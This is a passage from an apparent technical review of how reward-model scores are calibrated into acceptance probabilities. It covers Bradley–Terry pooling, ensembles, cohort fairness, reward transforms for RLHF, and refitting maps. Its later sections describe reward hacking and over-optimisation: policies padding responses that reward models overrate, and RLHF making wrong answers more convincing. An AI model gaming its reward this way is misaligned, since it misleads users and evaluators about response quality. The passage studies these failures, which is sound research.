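Experts' acceptance rises with the score, so a calibration map can fit it exactly. For beginners, any map that preserves the order of the scores must give the short answer at least as high a probability as the detailed one. If both answers have the same number of labels, the best fit is 55% for both, which is 15 points off for each.

PEBS has the same limit. It predicted the preferred response in 68.3% of pairs both with and without a separate line for each person. A person's line can change the order of two responses only if its slope is negative, which happened for one of the 1,394 people. Separate lines did reduce the logistic loss on pairs by 5.7%, because slopes change the size of score differences, but this gain came from a minority of people.

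To fit different tastes, the score has to depend on the person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few reward functions that all annotators share and gives each annotator weights that add up to 1. Suppose one shared function scores the short answer 3 and the detailed one 0, and a second scores them 0 and 3. An annotator with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives the short answer 2.1 and the detailed one 0.9, and an annotator with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 reverses the order. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person a separate reward function and infers a new person's function from a few example preferences. Both methods use the Bradley–Terry model, so each person's scores are still fixed only up to an added constant, and predicting acceptance still requires acceptance labels.

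It isn't clear how much individual tastes matter in practice. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 of the PRISM participants return after two years and each chat with four unlabelled language models. People preferred models fine-tuned on PRISM preferences to a generic model and to one that received a description of the user. But fine-tuning on a person's own past ratings was only marginally better than fine-tuning on everyone's pooled preferences. People may share most of their tastes, or 46 ratings each, collected two years earlier, may be too few to learn the differences.

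### What a pooled fit recovers

Most preference datasets combine many people's choices without recording who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that training on such data with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their average chance of being preferred to the others. This holds if annotators compare all pairs of responses equally often and each response's score can be fitted freely. The ranking is the same as that produced by a voting rule called the Borda count.

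Their example is an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users find a paragraph about it slightly annoying and lose 1 unit of benefit, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Including the paragraph then benefits users by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But the answer without it scores higher by log 4, or 1.39, because 80% of comparisons favour that answer and the comparisons don't record how much each person gains or loses.

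The pooled ranking doesn't simply follow the majority either. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Preferred to the other two, on average | If the 60% report A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

B gets the highest score, although most annotators like A best. If the majority understood this, they could give A the highest score by pretending to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

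The pooled scores rank responses by average benefit if differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. But the researchers prove that, in general, no method can recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. An acceptance map fitted to the pooled scores keeps their order, so even a map calibrated only for the students who need the grant would serve them poorly.

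The same thing happens when one dataset mixes two sets of instructions, as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons do. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 4% of prompts, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 25% for one trained on both.

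They also trained models that give each response a mean and a variance, using the formula that Fang and colleagues later combined with anchors. Differences between the means explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture. A low figure can therefore be a sign that annotators are applying different standards, but it doesn't identify them.

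### An ensemble that votes like the annotators

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) preserve disagreement among annotators without needing to know who they are. They train several reward models and give each a weight. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, models with a total weight of 70% should score A higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the share of annotators matches the share of model weight for every pair, and they measure its error by the average squared gap between the two.

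A small ensemble of reward models can approximate the share of annotators who prefer one response to another. Suppose k annotators are drawn at random and a separate reward model reproduces each one's choices. If a share p of all annotators prefers A, the share among the k drawn has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical gap between the two shares is therefore at most 10 percentage points, however many annotators there are. A good small ensemble therefore exists, but this argument doesn't provide a way to find it. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known shares.

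Their practical method adds one model at a time. It trains each new model on the gap between the annotators' shares and the current ensemble's shares, then readjusts all the weights. They tested it on four datasets with several judgments per pair, though one, PersonalLLM, used scores from models instead of people. Ensembles of two to four models matched the shares better than any single model could by casting one firm vote per pair, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

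That comparison uses a weak baseline. On a pair that splits 70 to 30, a single firm vote has a squared error of at least 0.09, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% exactly, with a score difference of about 0.85. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts the shares better than one reward model trained on soft labels. The ensemble's advantage is that each member has its own consistent ranking, which a developer can use to train a separate policy.

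If only the shares matter, one model can predict them directly. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read two responses and state the probability that a random annotator prefers the second. On one of two base models, their best method had a lower average squared error than temperature scaling (0.076 compared with 0.084) but a slightly higher expected calibration error. The labels came from another language model playing different personas, so the shares may not resemble those of real people.

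The members of an ensemble also don't correspond to cohorts, because infinitely many mixtures of people can usually produce the same preference shares. Suppose annotators split evenly on two pairs, each with a short and a detailed answer. The same half may prefer the short answer both times, or each annotator may prefer the short answer in one pair and the detailed answer in the other. The shares also don't show how many people would accept an answer. Treating rejection as one more response, as Rho and Lee do, would help, because the total weight of the models that score an answer above rejection would then estimate the share of people who accept it.

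### Who defines the cohorts

Fitting a separate map for each cohort requires someone to decide which cohorts count, a choice that ensembles avoid. Halpern and colleagues argue against fixed groups because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. The PRISM data support this argument, at least for rating habits. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained people's offsets and slopes. Only the link between gender and the offset was statistically reliable, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. Cohorts based on use, such as the programming language or the kind of task, might do better, but these data don't test that.

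A developer can also choose groups that hide a problem, as the table of beginners and experts showed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose checking every sufficiently large group that a simple rule can pick out from the recorded data. This makes it harder for a developer to choose convenient groups, but it can't protect a group whose defining trait nobody recorded.

Small cohorts are the hardest to calibrate. With only 20 labels, a 20-point error in the calibration map could easily go unnoticed. Checking 50 cohorts in ten score bands, with 100 labels per band, would take 50,000 labels. Even if all 50 were perfectly calibrated, a test at the 5% level would flag two or three by chance. Shrinkage lowers the average error across cohorts, but it pulls the smallest cohorts' estimates most strongly towards the overall average. If the cohort with 20 labels really accepts 90%, the estimate of 74%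 is 16 points too low. The average also depends on who took part, and PRISM's participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual preferences matter to a decision.

Some may also object to using group membership at all, but without it no prediction can be right for both beginners and experts. One difficulty with using it is that calibration conflicts with some other ideas of fairness, such as the idea that accepted suggestions should have the same average prediction in both groups. After separate calibration, that average was 80% for beginners and 40% for experts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that equalising these averages is generally impossible for calibrated predictions when the underlying rates differ. They compare this to forecasting rain for a wet city and a dry one. Even the wet city's sunny days had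 a high forecast chance of rain, although the forecast was correct.

The other difficulty is that a cohort with low standards may receive worse responses. Under the Rasch model, if one cohort's standard is 0 and another's is 4, a filter that requires a 75% chance of acceptance passes scores above 1.1 for the lenient cohort and above 5.1 for the strict one. Beginners may be lenient only because they don't notice bugs. A developer can limit how much worse their responses get by also requiring a minimum score for everyone.

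Participants in *PRISM-X* viewed methods that ask for their preferences more favourably than methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

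## What calibration changes when responses are selected or a policy is trained

A strictly increasing calibration map preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change decisions that depend only on that order, such as picking the winner of best-of-n or accepting a fixed share of responses, like the top 80%. Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it gives all the scores on one step the same value, so the developer has to break ties with the original scores.

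Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, checked this with 44 image classifiers. For each one, they set the confidence threshold that accepted 80% of a set of ordinary images, then applied it to two sets of photographs, one of images on a screen and one of printed images. Platt scaling, fitted on the ordinary images, rescaled both the confidences and the threshold. No decision changed in any of the 88 combinations of classifier and photograph set. The algebra guarantees this whenever the fitted slope is positive, so the experiment confirms the calculation more than it adds evidence.

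A developer can aim for a target acceptance rate without calibrated probabilities. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a procedure that finds the lowest threshold at which the answers that pass in a labelled sample reach a target accuracy, then tests it on held-out answers. The same procedure would work if the labels recorded whether people accepted each response instead of whether it was correct. It uses only the labels and the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing map to the scores changes the threshold but not which responses pass.

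### Fixed probability thresholds

Calibration does change decisions when the threshold is a fixed probability. Wei and colleagues also accepted every image on which a classifier's confidence reached 90%, or 50%, before and after Platt scaling:

| Photographs and threshold | Accepted before | Accepted after | Errors among accepted, before | Errors among accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, 90% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
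| Screen, 50% | 70.3% | 71.2% | 19.8% | 20.6% |
| Print, 90% | 16.6% | 15.3% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| Print, 50% | 30.5% | 30.4% | 39.9% | 42.7% |

At the 90% threshold, the error rate fell by about a third, although the classifiers accepted almost as many images. Platt scaling doesn't change how a single classifier ranks images, only where the cut-off falls in that ranking. The average error rate probably fell because scaling raised the cut-off for over-confident classifiers and lowered it for under-confident ones. At the 50% threshold the error rate rose slightly, so better probabilities don't guarantee fewer errors at every threshold.

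A calibration map fitted on other data did not fully correct the confidences on the printed images. If confidences of 90% or more were calibrated, at most 10% of the accepted images would be misclassified, but 11.2% were, even after scaling.

Calibration changes more decisions when more scores lie near the threshold. In *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (2026), a study of image generators, calibration changed the choice between allowing, flagging and intervening for up to about 17% of samples, though the new decisions aren't necessarily better.

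### Averages and policy training

As with the isotonic map of Landesberg and Narayan, an increasing map can also reverse the order of two averages. Suppose two policies each answer the same two prompts:

| | Scores of the two responses | Average score | Average after σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 6 and −2 | 2 | 56% |
| Second policy | 1 and 1 | 1 | 73% |

The score of 6 outweighs the −2 in the first policy's average score, but the sigmoid limits each response's contribution to at most 1. If the mapped values were acceptance probabilities, the second policy would be better for a developer who wants the most accepted responses.

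This matters for training because reinforcement learning maximises an average. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the language model before this training:

average of u(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

Here u is the reward, which can be the score r itself or any function of it, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

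π_ref(y | x) · e^(u(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference policy. Ideal training therefore changes the relative frequency of two responses by a factor of e^((u₁ − u₂)/β).

If the reward is the raw score, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels. Multiplying all scores by *a* has the same effect as dividing β by *a*, so it only changes how far the policy moves. A curved map such as the sigmoid changes the relative sizes of improvements. Each prompt's constant then matters, because it determines which part of the curve the scores lie on.

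### The log-sigmoid of a centred score

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a curved map from the goal that the trained policy should write what the reference policy would write if one kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies each response's probability by the chance that the response is good. With β = 1, the formula above multiplies it by e^u, so the reward should be the logarithm of that chance.

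Preference scores don't give the chance that a response is good, so Wang and colleagues define "good" as preferred to a reference response to the same prompt. The reward is then

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reference response's score. The prompt's arbitrary constant cancels in the subtraction.

Suppose people prefer one response to the reference response 99% of the time and a second response 99.9% of the time. Most readers would notice little difference between the two. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's frequency relative to the first by about 10. Training on the log-sigmoid of the scores multiplies it by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

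For harmlessness, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response. For helpfulness, they set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 responses. Using log σ(r) without a reference did worse than using the raw score. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the formula for the ideal policy implies. Sum-to-zero regularisation would not supply the reference, because it fixes an average score, not the score of a good response to each prompt.

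The transformation also changes what a sum of rewards means. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their log-odds add up to 4.39 in both cases, so summing the raw scores gives both responses the same reward. Summing the log-sigmoids gives the logarithms of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45, so the first response gets a higher reward. If the judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, these products are the chances that it is good in both respects, which makes the first response 1.8 times as likely to be good in both.

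In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model and Anthropic's preference data, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw score at every distance from the reference policy. It also reduced two habits that the reward models score too highly, answering in lists and telling users to consult a professional. The paper shows these results only in plots. One of the two judges was a larger reward model trained on the same preference dataset, so it may share some of the smaller reward model's errors. The other judge, a prompted language model, gave the same ordering.

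A developer with an acceptance map g could use log g(r) as the reward instead. The derivation is the same, but "good" would then mean accepted rather than better than a chosen reference.

### Calibration against the policy's own responses

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses "calibration" in a different sense. Its calibrated reward C(x, y) is the share of the reference policy's responses to prompt x that score lower than y, with ties counting half. If 83 of 100 responses score lower and none tie, C is 0.83. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores leaves C unchanged, so C doesn't depend on their scale or on a constant added to all the scores for a prompt.

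The calibrated reward is a percentile rather than an acceptance probability. The estimate uses 100 responses per prompt, which gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Once a response scores higher than all 100, raising its score further does not increase its calibrated reward.

They then transform the percentile to suit how the policy will be used. If users see a single draw, C itself is the best reward for winning against the reference policy. If they see the best of four draws, e^(10C) works better. It increases 148 times as much when C rises from 0.9 to 1 as when C rises from 0.4 to 0.5, which favours a policy that occasionally writes an excellent response. Such a policy does well when only the best of four counts. When an attacker draws repeatedly in search of a harmful response, the worst draw counts, so the researchers use −e^(−10C), which gives the most weight to improving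 the lowest percentiles.

Compared with the best alternative methods, InfAlign raised best-of-n win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries, and worst-of-n win rates by up to 5% for harmlessness. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with people's choices on only 76% to 78% of pairs, so the smaller gains may not hold with human judges.

Wang and colleagues' map gives the least weight to improving responses that are already good, whereas e^(10C) gives the most weight to improving them. The best shape for the map therefore depends on how people will select responses after training, which can't be determined from the acceptance labels.

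### A bounded reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use

u = σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers the policy's response to the reference policy's. It always lies between 0 and 1. The table shows how much reward the policy gains from raising a score by one point:

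| Change in r − r_ref | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −5 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.380 | 0.231 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With the raw score, the sixth point adds as much reward as the first, so training can always gain by pushing one response's score higher. With the sigmoid or log-sigmoid, points above 5 add almost nothing. If β is 0.1, training increases the frequency of a response that leads by 6 points, relative to one that leads by 5, by a factor of e^10 (about 22,000) with the raw score but only 1.04 with the sigmoid. The smaller increase is useful because very high scores often come from the reward model's errors. The sigmoid also adds little reward for improving very poor responses, while the log-sigmoid rewards those improvements almost as much as the raw score does.

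Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, for one pass through a set of prompts with each of several rewards. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared its answers with those of the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates below are adjusted for length:

| Reward | Win rate | Length relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Score from a reward model trained with an L2 penalty | 0.0% | 2.1 |
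| Standardised by running mean and spread | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Rescaled to the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Standardising is a linear map at any given moment, so it can't make the sixth point worth less than the first. Clipping failed, probably because its limits rose with the running mean as scores increased. Rescaling to the running minimum and maximum is also linear, but a single extreme score widens the range and shrinks every other reward, which in effect strengthens the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Raising that penalty directly, from 0.01 to 0.1, also lowered scores but raised the win rate.

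Training on the log-sigmoid worked far better than training on the raw score, but the resulting model was still slightly worse than the starting model. Wang and colleagues had reported a stronger result for the log-sigmoid, using different models, data and judges.

Part of the sigmoid's advantage may come from steadier training. PPO, the algorithm used here, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and very large rewards make that harder. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a critic. The advantage in the table therefore doesn't measure how much the sigmoid protects against the reward model's errors in general.

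### How a map goes out of date

Researchers call it over-optimisation when training keeps raising the learned score while the responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Fu and colleagues summarise those experiments as showing that optimising the learned reward more strongly can lower the gold reward.

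Fu and colleagues measured a newer and more extreme case in their own run with the raw score. The policy's average score on test prompts kept rising while its win rate fell almost to zero. A reward model that scores the new responses above the old ones predicts that the new ones will win more than half the time, so its predictions had become badly wrong. The researchers report that predicted preferences and actual win rates agreed well earlier in training.

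Keeping a reward model's scores finite doesn't prevent over-optimisation, because a policy can still find new responses that the model overrates by a finite amount. Hong and colleagues argue that the Beta prior in their Bayesian reward model guards against over-optimisation. The prior limits over-confidence about the training pairs, but it doesn't stop a policy from finding such responses. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, an L2 penalty in reward-model training made no visible difference to the outcome.

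An acceptance map can go wrong even before any training. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 20% of responses score 4 and people accept 90% of those. On hard prompts, only 1% score 4 and people accept 10% of those. All other responses score lower. A map fitted to single draws gives a score of 4 an acceptance probability of

(0.20 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1) / 0.21 = 86%.

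With best-of-32, nearly every easy prompt and 28% of the hard prompts yield a response that scores 4. People now accept only 73% of the winners that score 4, because the mix of prompts producing that score has changed. People's standards and the meaning of a 4 on any one prompt are the same as before. The higher thresholds that Rho and Lee use for larger n limit how many such winners pass.

The ideal policy in the formula above would cause the same kind of shift, because it reweights the responses to each prompt by their scores alone. Real training can go further because it adjusts parameters that all responses share, so the policy can pick up an easily learned habit, such as padding, that the reward model overrates. Suppose 5% of responses that score 4 are padded at first, and people accept 20% of the padded responses and 90% of the others. The acceptance rate at that score is then 86.5%.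 If training raises the padded share to 60%, the rate falls to 48%.

Training also moves responses towards scores that were rare in the labelled sample, where the map is least certain.

### What fresh labels can repair

Having people accept or reject 100 responses from the new policy would be enough to easily detect a fall from 86.5% to 48%, since the standard error is about 5 percentage points. With more labels, the developer can refit the map from scores to acceptance probabilities so that a score of 4 corresponds to its new probability. Refitting corrects fixed thresholds and estimates of the average acceptance rate for the current policy.

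Refitting an increasing map still can't correct a wrong ranking. If padded responses score 5 and concise ones score 3, best-of-n on the scores keeps picking the padded ones, even if people accept the concise ones far more often. Adding length as an input to the map, as Landesberg and Narayan did, could correct this fault, but in general the developer has to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons or acceptance labels that include the new kind of response.

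If the refitted map then serves as the reward, further training changes the responses again, so the map needs to be rechecked. Developers with enough users can keep the labels current by collecting new decisions after every update, as Cursor does.

Fresh labels also reflect the labellers' mistakes. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research in which RLHF made incorrect responses more convincing. If people accept more wrong answers after training because the answers sound better, a refitted map will correctly predict a higher acceptance rate.
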